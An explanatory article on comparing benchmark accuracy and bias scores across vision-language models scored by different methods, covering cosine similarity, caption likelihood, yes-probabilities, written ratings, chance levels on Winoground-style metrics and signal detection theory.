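# Comparing accuracy and bias scores across vision-language models that are scored in different ways

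## How the three types of model are scored

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes both images and text as input. Some only rate how well a caption fits a picture, while others answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, and publish the results in tables with one row per model.

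The rows of a results table often hold models that work in quite different ways. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers that the evaluator has to compare. It cannot write text. A recent GPT model writes answers, but a researcher who uses it through OpenAI's interface may see only the text. Getting benchmark answers from CLIP and GPT therefore takes two different procedures, and a gap between their scores can come from the models, the procedures, or both.

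### The parts of a benchmark score

A benchmark consists of items, each a test question with its candidate answers, such as a photograph and two captions, only one of them true. The *scoring function* turns a model's output on an image and a text into a number or a choice. The *decision rule* turns the scores into an answer, usually by taking the candidate with the highest score, but sometimes by accepting every candidate above a threshold. An aggregate metric then combines the answers to all items into one number, most commonly accuracy, the share of items the model got right.

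A benchmark from October 2026, presented by Kwon, DG and colleagues (2026) in *SAGE*, tests whether models can find the right picture for an ambiguous word. "Mortar", for example, can mean a building material, a weapon or a vessel. Each item gives the word, a short context and ten images, one of them correct. The test sets hold 463 items that mostly cover nouns, 1,264 that cover verbs and 1,243 that cover named entities. The scoring function gives every image a number, and the decision rule picks the image with the highest. Of the two metrics, Hits@1 is another name for accuracy. Mean reciprocal rank also gives partial credit when the correct image isn't ranked first. An item counts 1 if the correct image ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

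### What each type of model lets an evaluator read

A *dual encoder* has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, without access to the other's input. The evaluator can compute anything from the two vectors, but the model cannot answer questions. CLIP and Google's SigLIP are the usual examples. Dual encoders remain central to image search because they need little compute at scale. As Delisle and Perona (2026) point out in *CompoSET*, a search system can embed its images once, index them, and compare each new query with the stored vectors.

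An *open generative model* writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Its developer has published the weights, so evaluators can run it on their own machines and read those probabilities, even for a sentence the model would not have generated. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3 are examples.

A *proprietary model* also generates text from token probabilities, but outsiders see only what the company's interface returns, which varies by product. Kwon and colleagues could obtain log probabilities from GPT-4.1-mini for at most 20 candidate tokens, but got none from GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 in the configuration they used. The company sets these limits, and they don't indicate the model's visual ability.

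Model type is a different thing from *model family*. A family is a line of related models, such as the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which evaluators can score with the same function. On SAGE the larger Qwen3-VL averages 64.5 Hits@1 over the three test sets and the smaller one 57.1. Both figures come from the same prompt and the same formula. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best model in the table, averages 77.2, and between 64.5 and 77.2 the formula changes along with the model. (Kwon and colleagues sometimes write "family" for a whole type, so the word needs watching.)

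### Similarity of embeddings

For a dual encoder the standard score is the cosine of the angle between the image embedding $v$ and the text embedding $t$:

$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

The similarity score can run from −1 to 1, but the differences that decide an item are often tiny. Delisle and Perona built pairs of images that differ by a single edit, such as the colour of one tin, and tested 22 dual encoders on them. The encoder that separated the captions most clearly scored the right one 0.0175 higher than the wrong one on average, counting only the cases it decided correctly.

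Many papers turn cosines into probabilities. With $K$ candidates, the softmax function gives candidate $k$

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\cos_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a number the model learns in training. A small $\tau$ stretches small differences. CLIP's original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), starts training at $\tau=0.07$ and does not let the multiplier $1/\tau$ rise above 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) simply writes CLIP's output as 100 times the cosine.

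The result is a probability only relative to the candidates supplied. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of how such models value museum objects, warns that these scores shift with the temperature and the number of candidate prompts. An evaluator can therefore lower the probability CLIP assigns to a caption by adding another caption to the list.

SigLIP's training avoids this. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), each image-text pair is its own yes-or-no problem, with probability

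$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(a\cos(v,t)+b))}$$

for a learned scale $a$ and a learned bias $b$. The bias starts at −10 because nearly all the pairs in a training batch are mismatches. In this form the probability of one pair does not depend on any other. But evaluators often give that advantage up again. As *BiCLIP* (2026) notes, they typically run SigLIP's scores through a softmax over the candidate classes when they classify images, and $b$, which is the same for every candidate, then cancels out. "SigLIP's probability" can mean either number.

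### The match head

A dual encoder compares two finished summaries. A model with cross-attention lets the words of the caption draw on the parts of the image while it processes them, and so arrives at one joint representation of the pair. BLIP, a model from the company Salesforce, has such a component. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, put a single linear layer on top of the joint representation, the match head, which outputs one value for "matched" and one for "unmatched". The score is

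$$P(\text{match}\mid v,t)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{match}}}}{e^{z_{\text{match}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

This score is calculated for a single image-caption pair, so a threshold can serve as the decision rule. Li and colleagues clean web data this way, discarding every caption that the match head labels as unmatched. But a score of 0.8 can't be read as an 80% chance that the pair matches, because training deliberately favours wrong captions that resemble the right one, and a benchmark contains a different mix of pairs.

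"Image-text matching" is BLIP's name for this head, but in SAGE, Kwon and colleagues use the term for CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a CLIP-based system, which they score by embedding similarity.

### The likelihood of a caption

A generative model offers another route. The evaluator feeds it the image and a finished caption with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$, and reads how probable the model finds each token given the image and the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of the caption is the sum

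$$\log P(t\mid v)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log P(t_k\mid t_{<k},v)$$

Each term is zero or negative, so a longer caption tends to score lower whatever the picture shows. The usual remedy is to divide by $m$, the number of tokens. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) do this and then take the exponential to get a score between 0 and 1, which they call VisualGPTScore. They point out that computing it is at least as efficient as using the match head, because the model can evaluate all of a caption's tokens in parallel.

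Dividing by length can change the results considerably. Delisle and Perona report that for BLIP-2, a successor of BLIP, leaving out this step inflates accuracy at choosing captions by about 11 percentage points on SugarCrepe, a benchmark of true captions and slightly altered false ones. Two teams could therefore run the same model on the same items, both describe their method as "caption log-likelihood", and publish figures about 11 points apart.

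The score also depends partly on how common the wording is, because a model trained on text assigns common phrases a higher probability than rare ones even without an image.

### The probability of "yes"

The evaluator can also put the caption into a question and read how strongly the model leans towards "yes". The standard version is VQAScore, from Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. Their template is: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability of "Yes" as the answer:

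$$\text{VQAScore}(v,t)=P(\text{“Yes”}\mid v,q(t))$$

where $q(t)$ is the question made from the caption. Lin and Pathak's team stress that the model has to expose answer likelihoods, since a bare "yes" would not separate a caption it barely accepts from one it is sure of.

SAGE uses a close relative of this score for its open models. Kwon and colleagues ask for a one-token answer, add up the probability of "YES", "Yes" and "yes", do the same for the three spellings of "no", and compute

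$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{m_{\text{yes}}}{m_{\text{yes}}+m_{\text{no}}}$$

where $m$ stands for the summed probability. The division matters when the model leaves some probability on other openings, such as "The" or "It". Suppose one candidate gets 0.45 for yes and 0.05 for no, and another gets 0.60 and 0.30. The plain probability of "yes" favours the second candidate. The normalised one favours the first, by 0.90 to 0.67. Papers don't always make clear which of the two they used.

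### Answers in text

If the interface returns only text, one of the evaluator's two main options is *forced choice*, which means showing the model all the candidates and having it name one, by letter or by repeating a caption. Delisle and Perona use this method for Claude and Gemini models, with two candidates per question. They ask every question twice with the options swapped, because the models favour a position. Forced choice doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers its answer, so a slight preference and a strong one can produce the same letter. It also can't be used to calculate a mean reciprocal rank over ten images, because the model picks one image without ranking the other nine.

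The alternative is *pointwise scoring*, in which the model judges each candidate alone and the evaluator compares the judgements afterwards. All the functions in the previous sections are pointwise, at least before any softmax. A model that returns only text writes out its pointwise score as a number. Kwon and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means a perfect match, 70 to 90 a clear match, 40 to 60 an ambiguous or partial match, 10 to 30 a likely mismatch, and 0 a clearly wrong sense.

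The model generates the written number as text, producing "85" the same way it produces any other word, even though the number looks like a probability in percent. If two of the ten images both get 90, the result depends partly on the rule used to break the tie.

### The three interfaces in SAGE

Put together, the SAGE table rests on three scoring functions, one for each type of model.

| Model type | Examples in SAGE | Input with each image | Score |
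|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | CLIP, SigLIP 2 | the context followed by the target word | inner product of the embeddings, then a softmax over the ten images |
| Open generative | Qwen3-VL, InternVL 3.5, Gemma 3 | instructions to act as a strict judge and answer YES or NO | normalised probability of "yes" |
| Proprietary | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 | instructions to act as a strict judge and write a number | whole number from 0 to 100 |

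The third row exists because GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 returned no log probabilities. GPT-4.1-mini did return some, but Kwon and colleagues used the written rating for it too, so that all the proprietary models would be scored the same way. They argue that mixing scoring methods is acceptable because the scores are used only to rank ten images within an item. That ranking doesn't depend on whether a rating of 80 means the same thing on different items, or on what cosine it would correspond to.

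That defence covers the units of the scores, but not the difference in inputs shown in the third column. The instructions for the generative models explain that the target word is ambiguous and that an image of a different sense is wrong, while CLIP receives only a string of words. This is hardly an error in the design, since CLIP could not use instructions, but it means that the rows differ in the input given to the model as well as in the output that was scored.

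Other researchers assign the scoring functions differently. Delisle and Perona score open generative models by mean caption log-likelihood, where SAGE uses "yes" probabilities, and they decline to compare the results directly with those of their dual encoders. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, lists a function for each of four models: a rescaled cosine for CLIP, the match probability for BLIP, the normalised "yes" probability for the open model LLaVA, and a cosine between pooled internal vectors for Qwen3-VL. Elsewhere, the paper describes Qwen3-VL as answering a yes-or-no question. The headline result is 62.8 for Qwen3-VL against 9.0 for CLIP on a test of captions that share the same words, and the Qwen3-VL score could have come from either function.

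### One item, four scores

In an invented example, the image shows a red mug standing on a book. The candidate captions are "a red mug on top of a book", which is true, and "a book on a mug", which is false. Four functions might give them the following scores.

| Scoring function | True caption | False caption | Difference | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −1 to 1 |
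| Mean log-likelihood per token | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0 and below |
| Normalised probability of "yes" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| Written rating | 95 | 70 | 25 | 0 to 100 |

All four pick the true caption, so the item counts equally toward accuracy for each. But the differences in the fourth column are in different units: cosine, log probability per token, probability, and points on a written scale. The second and third rows both show a half only by coincidence.

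Small choices within a scoring function can change these numbers a lot. With CLIP's multiplier at 100, a softmax turns cosines of 0.27 and 0.25 into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. At the starting temperature of 0.07, which is a multiplier of about 14, the same cosines give 0.57 and 0.43. If the evaluator keeps the multiplier at 100 and adds a third caption with a cosine of 0.26, the true caption's probability drops from 0.88 to 0.67, although neither the image nor that caption has changed.

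None of these variations changes the order, but length normalisation can. If each word counts as one token, the true caption has eight tokens and the false one has five, so their summed log-likelihoods are −12 and −10. The false caption has the higher sum because it is shorter.

### What survives a change of scale

The worked item mixes two kinds of information, which measurement theory separates into ordinal and interval scales. On an *ordinal* scale only the order means anything, as with finishing places in a race. Any increasing transformation preserves the order, that is, any function $f$ for which $f(x)>f(y)$ whenever $x>y$. Dividing cosines by a temperature is such a transformation, and so is the softmax within an item, which is why Kwon and colleagues could drop theirs without changing any Hits@1 figure. On an *interval* scale equal differences also mean equal amounts, as with heights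 above sea level, and only a change of unit and zero point preserves this. Bhattacharya's rescaled cosine, $\tfrac12(1+\cos)$, is such a change. It halves every difference, so 0.02 becomes 0.01, but a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large. Other increasing transformations can change the relative sizes of gaps. For example, the probabilities 0.50 and 0.60 are as far apart as 0.89 and 0.99, but in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the first gap is 0.4 and the second is 2.5. Written ratings are probably best treated as ordinal, since nothing in the prompt makes the step from 60 to 70 equal to the step from 90 to 100.

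Hits@1 and mean reciprocal rank use only the order of candidates within an item, so none of the changes of scale described above affect them. A change of scoring function can, because a cosine is not a transformed likelihood and the two can rank the candidates differently. BLIP allows a comparison within a single model, since one set of trained weights contains an embedding similarity, a match head and a caption decoder. Lin and colleagues scored BLIP all three ways in a 2023 study. On a test with one intact caption and four scrambled versions of it, similarity found the intact one 41.7% of the time, the match head 51.3% and caption likelihood 99.5%. The photographs contributed little to that last figure. Caption likelihood still reached 99.1% when random noise replaced them, because the decoder can tell good English from scrambled English without the image. On ImageNet, where the model has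 to pick one of 1,000 labels for a photograph, the match head scored 37.4% and caption likelihood 18.6%.

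## Three positions on comparing models of different types

The same BLIP weights can give such different results depending on which score the evaluator uses that scoring CLIP one way and GPT another in the same table needs some justification. Some researchers put every model in a single table and compare accuracies directly, however the answers were produced. Others report each type separately and warn against comparing them. A third group tries to remove the difference by giving all models the same task or by converting all outputs into the same kind of answer. Few papers argue for their choice at length. The reasons are mostly in methods sections and appendices, and some papers follow one position in the text and another in the tables.

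### One table for all models

The argument for a single table is that users choose between whole systems. Someone matching photographs with captions wants to know which combination of weights, prompt and scoring function gets the most answers right. On this view, if CLIP scores lower because cosine similarity is a crude measure, the comparison is still fair, since anyone who uses CLIP will use cosine similarity too.

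The usual metrics fit this view well. An item in Winoground, a widely used benchmark, has two images $I_0, I_1$ and two captions $c_0, c_1$ that contain the same words in a different arrangement. Bhattacharya defines the metrics for any function $s$ that turns a caption and an image into a number. The text score is 1 if

$$s(c_0,I_0)>s(c_1,I_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(c_1,I_1)>s(c_0,I_1)$$

and 0 otherwise. So each image has to prefer its own caption. For the image score each caption has to prefer its own image, and the group score requires both. CLIP's cosine and LLaVA's probability of "yes" can both serve as $s$. Every comparison is between two numbers from the same model, so the units drop out.

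*PAIRBENCH* (Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to models that act as judges. Each model rates the similarity of two images, or an image and a caption, from 1 to 10. Matching pairs should get 10 and unrelated pairs 1. If one image is an altered copy of the other, for example rotated or blurred, the right score is 8 when the model is told to notice the change and 10 when it is told to ignore it. The main metric, normalised mutual information, measures how well the model's scores predict the right ones without requiring the same numbers. A judge that always gave 9, 5 and 2 where the right scores were 10, 8 and 1 would get full marks. Averaged over four datasets, the open model InternVL2.5-8B scores 55.05% and a version of GPT-4o 53.95%. A researcher looking for a cheap judge can use this comparison without knowing anything about token probabilities.

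For pairs of images, Feizi and colleagues add image encoders to the comparison, including CLIP's, after rescaling their cosines to the same 1-to-10 range. The encoders beat the open generative models most of the time and roughly match the proprietary ones, and they cost much less to run. The comparison is useful, but the evaluators help the two kinds of system in different ways. They tell a generative model to ignore rotation. An encoder takes no instructions, so they feed it five randomly rotated versions of each image and average the embeddings. A defender of the single table would call this normal use of an encoder, while a critic would point out that the evaluator has done part of the task.

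Bias benchmarks also use single tables. Researchers had run earlier datasets such as VisoGender, a set of photographs of people at work, mainly on CLIP. *VLBiasBench* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) ranks 15 open generative models together with GPT-4o and Gemini. In one part, the model writes a story about a person in a generated picture, and VADER, a rule-based program, rates the story's tone from −1 to 1. The bias score is the gap between the highest and lowest group averages, so a model that writes much warmer stories about one race than another gets a high score. To exclude neutral stories, Wang and colleagues count only ratings above 0.5 or below −0.3. They justify the uneven thresholds by saying they only want to rank the models, and they report that the ranks barely change without the thresholds.

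GPT-4o ranks among the five least biased of the 17 models in all four categories scored this way. Because of the cost, it was tested on only a random tenth of the data, but that probably doesn't explain its low score, since smaller samples make group averages noisier and tend to widen the range. Refusals are a more serious problem. Gemini declined to answer some items, which Wang and colleagues think lowers its apparent bias further. For someone choosing a product, a refusal is part of how the product behaves and prevents an insulting story, but it is missing data for someone who wants to know what the model associates with a group.

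### Separate results for each type

In CompoSET, their benchmark of image pairs that differ by one edit, Delisle and Perona include only dual encoders in the main table. They report generative models in an appendix, on 200 of the 1,776 items, and call the results not directly comparable "because the scoring primitive differs". Their results support this. The dual encoders are slightly better at choosing an image for a caption than at choosing a caption for an image. The better open generative models, when scored by caption likelihood, are much better at choosing a caption for an image, because a caption's likelihood also varies from image to image for reasons unrelated to how well it fits. A gap between the two types of model therefore depends on which direction the benchmark tests.

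They also dispute the premise that users choose between the two types of model. A dual encoder only has to compare stored vectors, but a proprietary model that picks between two candidates needs a new call every time, and CompoSET has four such questions per item, each asked twice. Delisle and Perona conclude that needing so many calls rules such models out for the kind of search that dual encoders serve, however accurate they are. If no user faces this choice, ranking the two has little practical use. The argument is weaker for smaller jobs, such as sorting a few hundred photographs, where either system would do.

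In SAGE, the benchmark of ambiguous words, Kwon and colleagues keep a native score for each model type and claim a consistent comparison only "within the proprietary-model family". One table lists all 16 models but marks the best and second-best results within each type.

In *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025) caution that the scores they adapted for generative models are "not perfectly comparable" to the original Winoground scores, which they use for CLIP-like models. Their benchmark, RocketScience, consists of 482 image-text pairs. Each item has two photographs and two captions, such as "A chair to the left of a table" and "A table to the left of a chair". For CLIP-like models, they compute Winoground's three scores from similarities, as above. Generative models are shown one image with both captions, or one caption with both images, and must choose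 the match. They consider the original scores slightly harder to do well on, because an encoder processes each text and each image separately.

They don't measure the difference, and it may not always be in that direction. Seeing both captions helps a model by telling it what to look for, but forced choice also allows a response bias towards one position, which a cosine cannot have. In RocketScience, the correct options for an item's four questions are always first, second, first, second, so a model that always picks the first option fails every item. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 0.00 in all six categories. A fixed preference for one position would produce that score, although other failures could too.

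How much the caveat matters depends on the size of the gap between scores. In the results table, NegCLIP (a version of CLIP trained on reordered captions) scores 0.01, GPT-4o scores 0.19 and the reasoning model o4-mini scores 0.89. A slightly harder test is very unlikely to account for the gap between NegCLIP and o4-mini, but it could account for some of the gap between NegCLIP and GPT-4o.

Researchers who separate the types still find it hard to avoid comparing them. Delisle and Perona write in their conclusion that the best proprietary model reaches three times the dual-encoder ceiling. Kwon and colleagues run significance tests between CLIP, Gemma 3 and GPT-5.6, one model of each type. They also rank all 16 models in a single list to check whether their three test sets agree. Such comparisons are understandable, since readers will make them anyway. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), a study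 of how models judge images, offers a compromise. Its table covers 60 combinations of model and task and labels how the evaluators obtained each score: from the first step of a locally run model's answer, from the full answer sequence, or through an API. Comparisons of generated answers appear separately. Readers can then decide which rows to compare.

### A common protocol

Some studies find that generative models classify images much worse than established vision models, while others find them about level with CLIP-style models. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) attributes this conflict to the evaluation protocols and to errors in the labels. ImageNet, the standard test, has 1,000 classes. A generative model that has the whole list in its prompt may still write "sneaker" where the list has "running shoe", and earlier evaluations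 marked such answers wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead embed answers that are not on the list with a text encoder and assign each to the nearest class name. Every model's answer is then one of the same 1,000 labels, whether the model is generative, a dual encoder or a conventional classifier.

All the models are scored on the same labels, but they are not tested in the same way. For each generative model, the main table reports the better result from two tasks, either choosing from the full list or naming the object freely and having the answer mapped to a class. Each generative model also gets the text encoder that works best for it. This can be defended as showing what each model is capable of, but it gives the generative models two attempts, while SigLIP and the conventional classifiers get one.

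Another solution is to have every model write its answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, describes how the Open VLM Leaderboard does this for more than 200 models. The leaderboard's software extracts the answers by exact matching or with a language model. Open and proprietary models can then be scored the same way, but CLIP cannot, because it does not generate text.

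Research on models that judge generated images supports giving every model the same forced choice. *GenArena* (2026) tested the same open models in two ways, rating each output alone and choosing the better of two. Choosing made them more accurate at judging image generation, editing and video, and competitive with leading proprietary models. If the proprietary models gain less from choosing, some of their lead when rating outputs alone came from the format. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other frontier models identical prompts "to ensure a fair comparison". It also found that choosing between two candidates was the most reliable method and rating a single answer was the least reliable.

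If a common protocol is to settle a comparison, though, other common protocols should give similar results. Kwon and colleagues scored GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Gemma3-12B with both of SAGE's methods for generative models. These are the shares of items in the noun test set for which the correct image ranked first:

| Scoring | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemma3-12B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main table: written rating for GPT, probability of "yes" for Gemma | 78.6 | 75.6 | 3.0 |
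| Probability of "yes" for both | 80.8 | 75.6 | 5.2 |
| Written rating for both | 78.6 | 58.8 | 19.8 |

Both models are scored the same way in each of the lower two rows, but the gap is 5 points in one and 20 in the other. Kwon and colleagues cite Gemma's drop as a reason to keep native scores, because a uniform rating would understate what open models can do. A defender of common protocols could answer that the middle row is also uniform and disadvantages neither model. That answer works for GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 returned no token probabilities, so the only common protocol available for them was the one that disadvantages Gemma.

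### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what accuracy means. People who use a single table assume that 40% correct is the same achievement in every row, which also requires that a model with no understanding would get the same score in every row. Hoehing and colleagues print one chance level, 0.17, for both encoders and generative models. If guessing scores higher under one scoring function than another, even defenders of single tables should want a correction. There would be less reason to separate the types if models generally kept their accuracy when only the scoring function changed, but BLIP's accuracy did change.

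All sides could agree to test the effect of the answer format by having one model answer the same items in two formats, but they would interpret the result differently. A 17-point drop like Gemma's matters a lot to anyone who wants to measure what a model can see. It matters less to someone who compares systems as people use them, provided that each model was tested in the format its users would choose.

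A change of units alters the size of a difference between group averages, which is a problem for bias scores but mostly not for accuracy. Wang and colleagues avoid it by measuring all 17 models in VADER points, which works only for models that generate text. Adding CLIP would require showing that bias measured in cosines corresponds to bias measured in the tone of stories. The natural test would use a model that can produce both embeddings and text. If its two bias scores were inconsistent, a single ranking of both types of model would be hard to defend.

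Anyone who hopes for a common protocol also has to show that repairs such as calibration, mapping answers to labels, and counterbalancing the order of options work. The best evidence would be that several reasonable repairs rank the models in the same order, which might persuade those who now separate the types. A defender of the single table could still object that the repaired model is no longer the one people use.

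Comparisons within a family seem safer because the scoring function stays the same, and none of these papers treats them as a problem in principle. But in VLBiasBench, two InstructBLIP models built on different sizes of the same language model, Flan-T5, are at opposite ends of the racial bias scores. The smaller has the highest score of the 17 models (0.225) and the larger has the lowest (0.014). Wang and colleagues read the answers and found that the smaller model had mostly answered as they expected, while the larger one had written extremely short replies, which gave VADER little to rate.

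## What accuracy means when the scoring function changes

Winoground is a good benchmark for checking whether equal accuracies in a table mean equally good performance, because researchers have tested all three types of model on it and disagree about the score expected from guessing.

### Winoground's three scores

Four experts wrote the 400 items in *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) and chose photographs for them. One item has the captions "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be a model's scores for the right image-caption pairs, and $w_0$ and $w_1$ its scores for the wrong ones.

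| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | $r_0$ | $w_0$ |
| Image 1 | $w_1$ | $r_1$ |

In this notation the text score compares along the rows and requires $r_0>w_0$ and $r_1>w_1$. The image score compares down the columns and requires $r_0>w_1$ and $r_1>w_0$. The group score's four inequalities amount to

$$\min(r_0,r_1)>\max(w_0,w_1)$$

So both right pairs must outscore both wrong ones, with no partial credit.

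The human baseline also depends on how it was scored. Crowd workers saw one image with one caption and said whether they matched, and each pair's score was the share of workers who said yes. People scored 89.5% on text, 88.5% on images and 85.5% on groups. Thrush and colleagues suspect that people would have scored substantially higher if they had seen both images and both captions together. In one item, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs, although the experts agreed that it fits one of them better.

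### Two chance levels for one metric

Suppose a model's four scores contain no information about which pairs are right, so that all $4!=24$ rankings are equally likely. The model passes the item if the two right pairs take the top two places, which happens in $2!\times2!=4$ rankings, so the chance level is 4/24, or 1/6. Delisle and Perona give this proof for CompoSET, which uses the same metrics.

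A model that answers by forced choice doesn't produce such a ranking. It answers four separate questions, one for each inequality, so if it guesses each answer independently, it passes the item with probability $(1/2)^4$, or 1/16.

The two results differ because pointwise scoring uses each number in both the text score and the image score. The chance level of the text score is 1/4 either way. But if a random scorer has passed the text score, each correct pair already has a higher number than one incorrect pair, so the correct pairs' numbers are probably high. The scorer then passes the image score with probability 2/3. A model that makes a new guess for each comparison passes the image score with probability 1/4, whether or not it passed the text score.

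Papers report both chance levels, sometimes alongside scores they don't apply to. Thrush and colleagues give 16.67% for their pointwise scores. Bhattacharya also scores every pair separately but gives 6.3%. CLIP's group score of 9.0% is above 6.3% but well below the correct chance level of 16.67%. When Bhattacharya masks the subjects and objects of the captions, BLIP scores 7.3%, which looks slightly better than chance but is less than half of what random scores would achieve.

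In RocketScience, a benchmark of spatial relations, Hoehing and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They give the chance level as 0.17 for all models, although the generative ones answer four forced choices, for which chance is 1/16. GPT-4o's 0.19 therefore looks like guessing, and they conclude that only reasoning models do better than chance. In fact, GPT-4o scores three times its chance level. Even if the benchmark's 482 image-text pairs make only 241 items, guessing would almost never reach 0.11. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.24, and Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.20, are also well above that, so all three models are doing better than guessing, though they are still poor at spatial relations.

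Both chance levels assume random guessing, but models often fail systematically. A model that prefers the same caption whatever the image shows gets half of the caption choices right but passes no groups. CLIP B/32 comes close to this on What's Up, a benchmark of simple spatial relations. Delisle and Perona found that, over all the prepositions, it got 51.2% of the single caption choices right and 1.2% of the groups. It chose the right caption 92.2% of the time when the answer was "on", but only 22.3% when it was "under". A group score far below 16.7% may therefore just reflect a strong response bias, and doesn't show that a model has the relations backwards.

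### The same sensitivity in different tests

Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. A model that performs above chance can score different percentages on different tests even when its underlying ability is the same. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse experiments on hearing and vision, provides a way to calculate the difference.

Assume that each image-caption pair gives the model some amount of evidence that the image and caption match. For mismatched pairs, this evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For matched pairs, the distribution has the same standard deviation, but its mean is $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"). The model's sensitivity is $d'$, the distance between the two means.

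In a yes/no test, an unbiased model says "yes" when the evidence exceeds the midpoint, $d'/2$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With two options the model picks the one with more evidence. The difference between the two amounts has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$. With $m$ options, the right one has to beat $m-1$ rivals:

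$$P_m=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density. A model with $d'=1$ gets about 69% right in the yes/no test, 76% with two options and 34% with ten.

| Sensitivity $d'$ | Yes/no | Two options | Ten options | Group score, four pointwise scores | Group score, four forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 34% | 46% | 33% |
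| 2 | 84% | 92% | 67% | 77% | 72% |

The last two columns apply the same assumptions to Winoground. Pointwise scoring gives each pair a single evidence value, which is used in two comparisons. Forced choice is assumed to produce new evidence for every question, so the model has more chances to make an error. Under these assumptions, the pointwise version is easier at equal sensitivity, although Hoehing and colleagues considered it slightly harder. However, seeing both options together in forced choice may well raise a model's sensitivity.

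The decision rule determines which column applies. SAGE's open models give a yes probability for each image, but the evaluator then takes the highest of ten, so their scores belong under "ten options", not "yes/no". Chance there is 10%, and scoring 67% requires more sensitivity than scoring 76% on a two-option test.

The table is unsuitable for converting published scores because its assumptions rarely hold. It assumes normal distributions with equal spread, independent errors and no bias towards an answer or a position. The yes/no column also assumes equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs, and the ten-option column assumes nine equally plausible wrong answers. In their 2024 work on VQAScore, Lin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 automatically generated questions about Winoground images, and it answered "yes" to 80% of those whose correct answer was "no". A model with $d'=1$ and that rate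 of false "yes" answers would score 58% in the yes/no test instead of 69%. Correlated errors can raise accuracy. If half the variance in the evidence is common to both options, perhaps because a dark photograph lowers the score of every caption, the common part cancels and two-option accuracy rises from 76% to 84%.

### CompoSET under three scoring functions

CompoSET applies the group score to nearly identical images. Delisle and Perona generated 80 detailed scenes and about 22 edited versions of each, changing one thing at a time, such as a colour, a count or a pose. One of the two researchers reviewed every image and discarded 22.4% of the attempted edits. An edit changes 8% of the pixels on average, while about 97% of pixels differ between the two images of a Winoground item.

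All 22 dual encoders had group scores below the chance level of 16.7%, ranging from 4.4% for CLIP B/32 to 13.9% for the largest SigLIP-2. The same SigLIP-2 model scores 49.5% on BiVLC, which uses the same metric but pairs each image with a separately generated one. Both scores are based on cosine similarity, so the 36-point difference must come from the items.

When an edit changed the colour of one object, the encoders scored between 17.2% and 52.4%. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders scored 5.8% or less. Delisle and Perona infer that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours. The group score alone can't establish that, because an encoder that ignores which object has which colour gives the two captions nearly equal scores for either image, and a slight preference for the same caption with both images is enough to make it fail every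 item.

Delisle and Perona scored the generative models by caption likelihood or by forced choice in both orders, with these results:

| Model | Scoring | Choosing captions | Choosing images | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | caption likelihood | 5.0% | 11.0% | 2.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | caption likelihood | 30.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | caption likelihood | 36.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | forced choice | 64.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
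| Claude Haiku 4.5 | forced choice | 46.5% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | forced choice | 71.5% | 47.0% | 42.5% |

These models were tested on only 200 of the 1,776 items. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 49%, far above any encoder's score. The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 both include SigLIP-2's 13.9%, so the data don't show how those three models rank.

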